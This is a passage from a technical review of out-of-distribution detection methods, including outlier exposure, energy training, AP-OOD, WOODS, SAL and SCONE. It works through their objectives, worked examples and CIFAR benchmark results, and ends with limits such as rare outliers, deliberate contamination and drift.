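| Outlier exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 / 55.1 | 93.3 / 27.6 | 82.6 / 84.7 |
| Energy training | 92.3 | 93.8 / 30.6 | 94.2 / 23.1 | 95.2 / 21.2 |
| Explicit outlier class | 94.4 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.1 |

The explicit outlier class gave almost perfect detection and the highest accuracy. Shah treats it as an upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison, arguing that it needs labelled outliers from the start. This is hard to accept, because outlier exposure and energy training used the same pictures and also needed them to be labelled as outliers.

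The results do not prove that an extra class is the better design. Shah trained the extra-class version from the ImageNet weights, but for outlier exposure and energy training, fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate. The extra-class version also used separate outputs instead of a softmax, a change that helped even without outliers. Together, these differences may explain the gap. Shah does not report how much results vary between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

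The study is good evidence that a small, general set of outliers can be useful. The network learned from pictures of assorted objects to reject cars, textures and flowers, although none of the training images came from these test collections. But a person can easily tell all three from an apple leaf. Shah mentions other crops and partly hidden leaves as likely problems in an orchard, and the tests include neither. A pear leaf, or an apple disease not on the list, would be a much better test of mismatch. OpenOOD's rule would require that ImageNet-O and the test sets share no categories, but Shah describes no check for this.

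The ordinary classifier's features already contained much of the information needed to detect flowers. When Shah scored each picture by its distance to the five nearest training leaves in feature space, the AUROC on flowers was 81%, close to the 82.6% from outlier exposure. After energy training, the same scoring method gave 98%. An operator without a suitable outlier collection could therefore try a feature-based score first.

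Outlier exposure from the start of training did not converge reliably with about 10,000 images, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found that it worked better than fine-tuning. Combining a large outlier weight with a high learning rate made the network give nearly uniform outputs for leaves as well as outliers.

### When outliers are scarce

For some tasks, nobody can collect a large outlier set. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. For a system that translates a less widely spoken language, few other texts in that language are available. A factory can record its machines for months while they run normally, but defects are rare, so it has few recordings of them.

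The AP-OOD detector can train with any number of outliers, including none. It works with language models, which turn each word or part of a word into a vector. A common approach averages a text's vectors and measures how far the result lies from the average for the training texts, but averaging can hide an anomaly. In one example, each in-distribution text has one vector near (1, 1) and one near (-1, -1), while each outlier has one near (-1, 1) and one near (1, -1). Both averages are close to (0, 0), so this approach cannot tell the texts apart.

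AP-OOD instead learns several weight vectors, each of which picks out the parts of a text most similar to it. It compares these parts with the corresponding parts of the training texts and adds up the squared differences to get a distance $d^2$. The probability that a text is ID is $e^{-d^2}$, so the loss is

$$d^2 \;\text{ for an ID text}, \qquad -\lambda\log\big(1-e^{-d^2}\big)\;\text{ for an outlier}$$

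With $\lambda = 1$, an outlier at $d^2 = 0.1$ has a loss of 2.35, and one at $d^2 = 3$ has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore moves outliers away from the ID texts. Without outliers, only the first part of the loss remains, and an extra term prevents the weight vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. The language model does not change.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles. They used 100,000 ID texts and between 0 and 10,000 outliers from C4, a large collection of web text. AUROC rose as they added outliers, and AP-OOD did better than the three other methods they compared at every outlier count. Together with the earlier image experiments, this suggests that extra outliers help most when there are few to begin with.

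Even without outliers, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 98.91% and an FPR95 of 4.67%, with ID as the positive class. The best earlier method had an FPR95 of 27.84%. A better way of using the model's internal vectors thus removed most of the errors that auxiliary outliers might have corrected. On a model that translates English into French, however, AP-OOD's lowest average FPR95 without outliers was 70.37%, so it still accepted most unfamiliar texts.

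The factory example remains untested. In their audio experiment, Hofmann and colleagues trained a network to recognise seven machines and used eight others as the test outliers. FPR95 fell from 36.43% with softmax confidence to 22.35% with AP-OOD, but the experiment measured detection of unfamiliar machines, not defects in familiar ones, and used no auxiliary outliers.

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of outliers shapes the boundary, which may be wrong for the task if the outliers met in use differ from those chosen. They also doubt how far results on a few test sets can show a general ability to detect outliers, since most possible outliers remain untested. They had to leave out one test set, ForumSum, which an earlier paper had used for the same summarisation task, because it had been retracted.

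### The case for offline outliers

The strongest evidence for offline outliers comes from the original outlier exposure experiments, in which Hendrycks and colleagues found large gains even when the training outliers were quite unlike the test outliers. The CIFAR-10 results on OpenOOD support this finding under a stricter rule, with training pictures of 597 kinds of object improving the detection of digits and textures. A mismatch in subject matter is therefore not always a serious problem.

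Collected outlier data fails most clearly when the test outliers come from the same source as the ID data. Using TIN-597 as the outlier set hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images, which share their origin, size and general appearance with the ID data. Outlier exposure also did little for held-out species and car models in the fine-grained tests described earlier. However, far-OOD detection got worse on ImageNet-200, so outlier data can fail even when the test outliers differ greatly from the ID data.

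Offline outliers also have the advantage of being available before any deployment data exist. An operator can inspect them and, at least after cleaning, knows that they are outliers. To test how well they work, the operator needs two kinds of test outlier: one from a source that supplied neither the ID data nor the training outliers, and one from the same source as the ID data but with different classes. For the apple classifier, the second kind would be photographs of other leaves from the same orchard, taken with the same camera.

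## Training on unlabelled data from deployment

A classifier in use keeps receiving unfamiliar inputs of the kinds it needs to reject. Storing them costs little, but they arrive without labels and mixed with familiar inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call such a collection wild data and model it as a mixture:

$$p_{\text{wild}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

The outlier share $\pi$ is the fraction of wild data that is OOD. If a CIFAR-10 classifier receives 1,000 pictures and 100 of them show tractors, $\pi = 0.1$. The operator usually doesn't know $\pi$ or which pictures show tractors. In the FPR95 figures below, ID inputs are the positive class.

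### How mixing weakens energy training

The simplest way to use wild data is to treat all of it as outliers. The ideal energy under energy training, derived earlier, then changes, because ID inputs now also appear on the outlier side of the loss. Let $\rho = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of true outliers at an input relative to the density of ID data. Putting $p_{\text{wild}}$ in place of the outlier density gives an ID share of

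$$s = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{wild}}(x)} = \frac{1}{2 - \pi + \pi\rho}$$

The table shows the resulting ideal energies for margins of -23 and -5.

| Outlier density relative to ID density | Clean outliers, π = 1 | Wild data, π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only ID data occur there) | -23.0 | -14.5 |
| 1 | -14.0 | -14.0 |
| 10 | -6.6 | -11.2 |
| 100 | -5.2 | -6.5 |
| Only outliers occur there | -5.0 | -5.0 |

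For any positive $\pi$, $s$ falls as $\rho$ rises, so the ideal ranking of inputs stays the same. But the gap between a pure ID input and a pure outlier shrinks from 18 to 9.5, and contrast falls far more at the ID end of the scale. The difference between a pure ID input and an input that is equally common in both groups is 9 with clean outliers but only 0.5 with wild data, and a network has to learn that difference from a finite sample.

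The squared penalty makes this harder because it pushes an image's energy up in proportion to how far it lies below the outlier margin. An ID image with an energy of -23 lies 18 below the margin and an outlier with an energy of -10 lies 5 below it, so the penalty pushes the ID image 3.6 times as hard. There are also many more ID images, since a batch of 128 wild images at $\pi = 0.1$ contains about 115 of them and 13 outliers.

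Outlier exposure has a similar problem. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and ten classes, the ideal confidence on a pure ID input whose class is certain falls from 1 to 0.72 when $\pi = 0.1$.

### Flagging as much wild data as possible

Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose WOODS (Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision), which trains a detector to flag as much wild data as possible, without giving wild inputs a fixed target. The detector may flag at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled ID data, and the classification loss must not exceed $\tau$. They credit Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) with an earlier version of this objective that did not include the classification task.

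To see why this works without labels, suppose a detector flags a share $a$ of ID inputs and a share $d$ of outliers. The share of wild data that it flags is

$$f = (1-\pi)\,a + \pi d$$

With $\pi = 0.1$ and $a = 0.05$, a detector that catches every outlier flags 14.5% of the wild data, and one that catches half of them flags 9.5%. ID inputs contribute 4.5 percentage points in both cases. Among detectors with the maximum allowed false-alarm rate, the one that flags the most wild data therefore catches the most outliers, whatever the value of $\pi$.

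The operator can also use this formula to find a lower bound on $\pi$, although the paper does not use it this way. Since $d$ cannot exceed 1, $\pi$ is at least $(f-a)/(1-a)$. For example, if the detector flags 14.5% of wild data and 5% of ID data, outliers make up at least 10% of the wild data, apart from sampling error.

Gradient descent cannot work with counts of flagged inputs, so WOODS replaces them with a smooth function of the energy, with the boundary at zero. In the sign convention used here, it minimises

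$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{wild}}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{wE(x)}}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-wE(x)}}\right] \le \alpha$$

and to the limit on the cross-entropy. The network learns the positive number $w$, which sets how sharply the loss changes around zero. With $w = 1$, an input with an energy of -3 has a loss of 0.05 if it is a labelled ID example and 0.95 if it is wild. (The first version of the paper defines energy without the minus sign. The later version adds it but leaves the exponents as they were, so its formula works only if $w$ is negative.)

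For any input, the two losses add up to one. The argument about counts therefore also applies to the smooth loss, because the ID part of the wild data again contributes a fixed amount once the ID limit is reached. The squared energy penalties do not add up to a constant.

The smooth loss also pushes ID images in the wild data less hard. Its slope is steepest at an energy of zero, where it equals 0.25 for $w = 1$, and falls below 0.0001 at an energy of -10. A wild image that clearly looks familiar therefore gets almost no push, whereas energy training pushes such images hardest. This could well explain much of the method's tolerance of mixing. The drawback is that outliers that start with very low energy also get almost no push.

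### Keeping within the limits

WOODS enforces its limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation. Each limit has two weights, $\lambda$ and $\beta$, that change during training. Training goes as follows:

1. Start from the deployed classifier, and draw 128 labelled ID images and 128 wild images.
2. Compute the wild loss, the ID loss and the cross-entropy.
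3. For each limit, compute the excess $c$, which is the loss minus its limit, and add $\lambda c + \frac{\beta}{2}c^2$ to the wild loss. Once the loss is far enough below its limit, this term becomes constant and stops affecting the network.
4. Update the network and $w$, and continue with new batches until the epoch ends.
5. Increase $\lambda$ in proportion to the remaining excess, or reduce it if the loss is below its limit.
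6. If the excess is still above 0.05, multiply $\beta$ by 1.1 or 1.5 as well.

If the ID loss is 0.15 and its limit is 0.05, the excess is $c = 0.10$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the added term is 0.11. If the excess is still 0.10 at the end of the epoch, a step size of 1 raises $\lambda$ to 1.1. $\lambda$ keeps growing until the network accepts enough ID images to meet the limit. Outlier exposure and energy training keep their loss weights fixed throughout training.

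Katz-Samuels and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and $\tau$ to twice the original network's classification loss. They found that training met the ID limit to within the tolerance of 0.05. The ID loss could therefore be as high as 0.10, so the limit is looser in practice than in the formula.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also prove a bound for a classifier with two classes. The loss on outliers exceeds the best achievable value by at most a sampling error divided by $\pi$. Compared with training on clean outliers, this multiplies the sampling error by 10 at $\pi = 0.1$ and by 100 at $\pi = 0.01$. The sampling error shrinks with more data only if the network cannot fit arbitrary labels, but large networks can. In the later version, they acknowledge this and argue that weight decay, a low learning rate and the classification task all restrain the network.

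### The harm done by ID images among the outliers

To measure the effect of mixing, Katz-Samuels and colleagues split the CIFAR training images in half, using 25,000 as labelled ID images and the rest as the ID part of the wild data. The outliers came from 300K Random Images, the cleaned subset of Tiny Images described in the previous section. They trained Wide Residual Networks with each method on the same mixtures and tested them on the usual six collections. The table gives average FPR95 in percent.

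| Outlier share π | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, energy training | CIFAR-10, WOODS | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, energy training | CIFAR-100, WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.70 | 16.99 | 11.79 | 74.87 | 65.12 | 58.36 |
| 0.1 | 17.67 | 12.69 | 8.87 | 73.79 | 62.32 | 53.38 |
| 0.2 | 14.12 | 9.57 | 7.29 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 50.25 |
| 0.5 | 8.53 | 7.20 | 5.68 | 51.67 | 51.65 | 47.50 |
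| 1.0 | 4.68 | 5.26 | 4.30 | 45.20 | 47.18 | 46.72 |

On CIFAR-10, reducing $\pi$ from 1.0 to 0.1 nearly quadruples the FPR95 of outlier exposure and roughly doubles that of WOODS. Even at $\pi = 0.05$, though, training on contaminated outliers gives all three methods a much lower FPR95 than the post-hoc energy score, which uses no outliers and has an FPR95 of 33.01%.

On CIFAR-100, training on wild data may detect outliers little better than post-hoc scores do. At $\pi = 0.1$, outlier exposure has an FPR95 of 73.79%, almost the same as the 73.60% of post-hoc energy, and its classification accuracy is three points lower than the original network's. Some of the difference in accuracy arises because the original network learned from all 50,000 labelled images. WOODS keeps the accuracy at 75.92% and detects many more outliers than outlier exposure, but its FPR95 of 53.38% is only slightly below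 the 54.04% of the Mahalanobis score, which needs no wild data.

WOODS has little or no advantage over outlier exposure when the outliers are clean ($\pi = 1.0$). Its FPR95 is slightly lower on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on CIFAR-100.

The table does not completely isolate the harm from ID images, because a smaller $\pi$ also means fewer outliers in each batch. If an epoch is one pass through the labelled images, the network sees about 1.25 million outliers during training at $\pi = 1.0$, counting repeats, and about 125,000 at $\pi = 0.1$. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 different outliers were nearly enough, so less variety probably explains little of the decline, but the weaker total training signal from outliers could explain some of it. Training with equally few outliers per batch and no ID images mixed in with them would separate the two effects.

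### When the wild outliers match the test outliers

The experiments above take their outliers from an offline collection, so they test resistance to contamination but barely test the main advantage of wild data, which is that it contains the kinds of outliers the system will encounter again. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested this separately by mixing images from each test collection into the wild data and testing on other images from the same collection. On CIFAR-10 at $\pi = 0.1$, the average FPR95 of WOODS fell from 8.87% to 3.13%. Outlier exposure reached 6.19% and energy training 9.01%.

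The later version of the paper presents these matching tests first, and its CIFAR-100 results show how much a match can matter. In Katz-Samuels and colleagues' tests at $\pi = 0.1$, WOODS accepted 71.67% of house-number images as in-distribution when the wild outliers were random web images, but only 0.52% when they were house numbers. Removing the in-distribution images from the wild data would have helped far less, since FPR95 with web images was still 62.13% at $\pi = 1.0$.

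Training on unlabelled data from deployment is close to ordinary supervised learning. That would be a flaw in a benchmark, but it is legitimate in a deployed system as long as the same kinds of outlier keep appearing. The result does not measure how well the detector handles kinds of outlier that first appear after training.

The experiment is probably easier than real use for two reasons. First, Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose the settings using held-out ID images and held-out outliers from the same source as the test outliers, which an operator could do only after labelling some wild data by hand. Second, every outlier came from a different collection than the ID images, so the network could separate them by resolution or processing. In a real stream, ID trucks and outlier tractors would be photographed by the same camera, without those differences.

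Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tried replacing the energy score with the output of a small additional network on top of the classifier's features. This lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 11.53% to 7.80% in the matching tests. They expect this version to do worse when the outliers change, because energy detects some outliers before any training on wild data, while the network starts with random scores.

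### Filtering the wild data first

WOODS trains on all the wild data. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first select the inputs that are probably outliers. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), uses the gradient of the classification loss, which describes how training on an input would change the network's weights. Familiar inputs should require little change. The procedure is:

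1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data and compute the average gradient over those data.
2. For each wild input, take the classifier's predicted class as the label, compute the gradient, and subtract the ID average.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the resulting vectors are longest overall, measured by the sum of their squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix they form.
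4. Score each wild input by its squared projection onto $v$.
5. Keep the inputs whose score exceeds a threshold that, for example, 95% of the labelled ID data stay below.
6. Train a detector to separate the labelled ID data from the kept inputs, together with the usual classification task.

Suppose the gradients have two components. Nine ID inputs have vectors no longer than 0.1, and one outlier has the vector (3, 4). The outlier dominates the sum, so $v$ is close to (0.6, 0.8). The outlier's score is about 25, and no ID input scores above 0.01.

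The filter depends on the classifier being less certain about outliers. By the chain rule, every gradient in the network is proportional to the differences between the predicted probabilities and the assumed label. The difference for the predicted class is 0.4 when its probability is 0.6, but only 0.01 when its probability is 0.99. The filter therefore usually misses an outlier that receives a very confident prediction, because its gradient is small. The detector can still learn to recognise that outlier if the filter catches similar ones with less confident predictions.

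With Textures as the wild outliers, Du and colleagues found that the filter missed 17% of outliers for CIFAR-10 and 30% for CIFAR-100. It wrongly selected 1.8% and 3.7% of the ID images as outliers. At $\pi = 0.1$, filtering 1,000 wild images for a CIFAR-100 classifier would therefore yield about 70 outliers and 33 ID images, raising the outlier share from 10% to about 68%. For CIFAR-10, the share would rise to about 84%.

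The remaining errors are also concentrated in a small group of ID images. With the energy loss and its margins of -23 and -5, the 96.3% of ID images that the filter removes from the wild data would regain an ideal energy of -23, apart from any overlap with true outliers. The other 3.7% would have a target of about -7 and look like outliers. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs can reject that whole group and still meet its threshold, which probably helps SAL's results at this setting. The wrongly rejected inputs would be ones that are already difficult to classify.

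### What the error bounds for SAL cover

Du and colleagues bound both kinds of filtering error. The bound on ID images that the filter wrongly keeps depends mainly on how well the best classifier can fit the ID data. Its other terms shrink with more labelled and wild data. The bound on missed outliers becomes small when the wild data produce gradients that differ enough from those of the ID data. They also bound the final detector's loss by the best achievable loss plus the effects of these filtering errors.

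This last guarantee is weaker when outliers are rare, because one of its terms multiplies the classification loss of the best classifier by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, which is 9 at $\pi = 0.1$ and 99 at $\pi = 0.01$. Even if only a small fraction of ID images are wrongly kept, they can then outnumber the outliers.

The theorems also require the number of labelled examples to grow in proportion to the number of adjustable weights. The experiments used 25,000 labelled images and a network with roughly two million weights, so the bounds are better read as explaining why the method can work than as guaranteeing that it works for these networks.

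### How SAL compares with WOODS

The next table gives results for CIFAR-100 at $\pi = 0.1$, with wild outliers from the same collection as the test outliers. All figures are percentages, and the averages cover five collections.

| Method | Places365, FPR95 | Textures, FPR95 | Average FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 60.24 | 27.89 | 18.89 | 71.65 |
| Energy training | 54.67 | 37.26 | 19.72 | 73.46 |
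| WOODS, energy | 37.90 | 17.92 | 11.53 | 74.79 |
| WOODS, additional network | 29.58 | 9.12 | 7.80 | 75.22 |
| SAL | 3.53 | 5.73 | 1.88 | 73.71 |

On house numbers and the two LSUN collections, every method in the table is already below 4%. Nearly 90% of SAL's improvement over the better version of WOODS comes from Places365. SAL is about 1.5 points less accurate than that version.

The choice of filter strongly affects detection. When Du and colleagues replaced their score with GradNorm, which uses the overall size of a different gradient, the average FPR95 rose to 23.84%, which is worse than outlier exposure with no filter. A poor filter can discard the outliers most useful for training the detector and keep difficult ID images instead.

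*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes HaloScope, which applies the same two steps to a language model's unlabelled answers. HaloScope uses the model's internal representations to estimate which answers are false, then trains a truthfulness classifier on those estimates.

### Familiar inputs that have changed

WOODS and SAL assume that the ID part of the wild data has the same distribution as the labelled ID data, which is often false in practice. Suppose a company trains a classifier on studio photographs and deploys it with an outdoor camera. A network could then flag every outdoor picture as OOD, including those of familiar classes, without flagging any of the labelled studio pictures. This would be a perfect solution under the WOODS objective, but the detector would reject every picture from the camera.

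A change in class frequencies alone can make WOODS reject many familiar images. Suppose trucks make up 10% of the labelled images and 50% of the familiar images in the wild data. If WOODS may wrongly flag up to 5% of the labelled images, it flags the most wild data by catching every outlier it can and letting all its false alarms fall on trucks. Even a perfectly trained network would then reject half of all trucks. An operator could reduce this effect by weighting the labelled images to match the class frequencies in deployment, but would have to estimate those frequencies from the classifier's predictions.

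*Feed Two Birds with One SCONE* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) adds a third part to the mixture, images of familiar classes in a changed style, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Its method, SCONE, aims to classify these correctly while still rejecting new classes. SCONE keeps most of the WOODS objective but requires labelled ID images to have energies below a negative margin, rather than merely below zero.

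The margin allows an ID image's energy to rise somewhat before the detector rejects it. If blurring raises a truck image's energy by 3, an image that starts at -1 crosses the boundary and is rejected, while one that starts at -6 only reaches -3 and is still accepted. The approach relies on changed images staying close to the originals in energy, which is more plausible for mild blur than for a drawing of a truck. A wider margin could also make outliers that resemble the ID classes harder to reject.

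Semantically coherent detection sorts images by what they show, regardless of which dataset they come from. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that a truck in an outlier dataset should still count as in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their method, unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), clusters labelled and unlabelled images together by their features. If labelled images of one class make up most of a cluster, UDG assigns the cluster's unlabelled images to that class. It trains the classifier to predict a uniform distribution over classes for the remaining unlabelled images, as in outlier exposure.

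For example, if 85 of the 100 images in a cluster are labelled trucks, UDG labels the other 15 as trucks too and trains the classifier on them, whereas SAL would only try to leave them out of the outlier set. However, a cluster of trucks may also contain tractors, which the network would then learn to classify as trucks.

In *Uncertainty-aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) assign images to clusters using optimal transport, which chooses all the assignments jointly to minimise the total transport cost, instead of sending each image to its nearest cluster. Their version also uses an energy-based estimate of uncertainty. Both clustering methods still need features that group images by content, which a network that has learned to recognise style may not provide.

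### Before launch, and when outliers are rare

No wild data exist before a system is deployed, so the first detector must rely on a post-hoc score or offline outliers. Protection is therefore weakest for the earliest unfamiliar inputs. WOODS suits this sequence well because it starts with a deployed classifier and improves a score that is already somewhat useful.

Collecting enough wild data may take a long time if outliers are rare. Suppose an operator has 25,000 wild inputs and one in a thousand is an outlier. A detector that flags 5% of ID inputs will flag about 1,250 ID inputs. Catching all 25 outliers instead of 5% of them adds just 0.095 percentage points to the share of wild data flagged. Random variation in the number of flagged ID inputs changes that share with a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so the signal that WOODS relies on is smaller than the noise. If one in ten inputs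 were an outlier ($\pi = 0.1$), the same improvement would add 9.5 points.

Filtering would still leave the outliers heavily outnumbered by ID images. If SAL's error rates on CIFAR-100 stayed the same, it would keep 17 or 18 of the 25 outliers along with about 920 ID images, raising the outlier share from 0.1% to only 1.9%. The published experiments with both methods go no lower than $\pi = 0.05$, which may be far above the outlier share in a well-chosen classifier's deployment data.

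A person could inspect the highest-scoring inputs and remove the familiar ones. Checking 940 images is much less work than checking 25,000, and it also produces labelled outliers for measuring the detector. Wild data are nearly free to collect but come without these labels, which an operator needs to calculate FPR95.

### Contamination on purpose and change over time

Anyone who can send inputs to a system can influence its wild data. Neither WOODS nor SAL accounts for an adversary, since both treat wild inputs as independent draws from a fixed mixture. An attacker could flood the system with familiar objects in an unusual style. WOODS would then tend to flag that style, denying service to ordinary users whose pictures share it.

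An attacker could make SAL miss real outliers by sending inputs with large gradients in a different direction. Suppose real outliers have the gradient (0, 4), and the attacker sends 100 inputs with the gradient (50, 0). With fewer than about 15,600 real outliers, the top singular vector points along the first component, so the real outliers have a score of zero and the filter discards them. Using several singular vectors might help. Du and colleagues found that this gave similar results to using one, but they tested it on wild data without an attack.

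Changes over time can do similar damage without any attacker. A detector trained on last month's stream has learned last month's outliers, and the difference between 0.52% and 71.67% on house numbers suggests how much worse detection could become if the outliers changed completely. Regular retraining shortens the delay before the detector adapts but cannot remove it. Retraining can also lead each new detector to reject more of the familiar inputs if those inputs change gradually, for example as a lens becomes dirty.

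The WOODS and SAL results described here come from mixtures of standard image collections with a fixed share of outliers, so they do not measure any of these effects. A more informative test would use a real stream of inputs in time order, training on one period and testing on the next. It would need a hand-labelled random sample from both periods, including familiar inputs, to show whether the detector was catching more outliers or rejecting more inputs of every kind.
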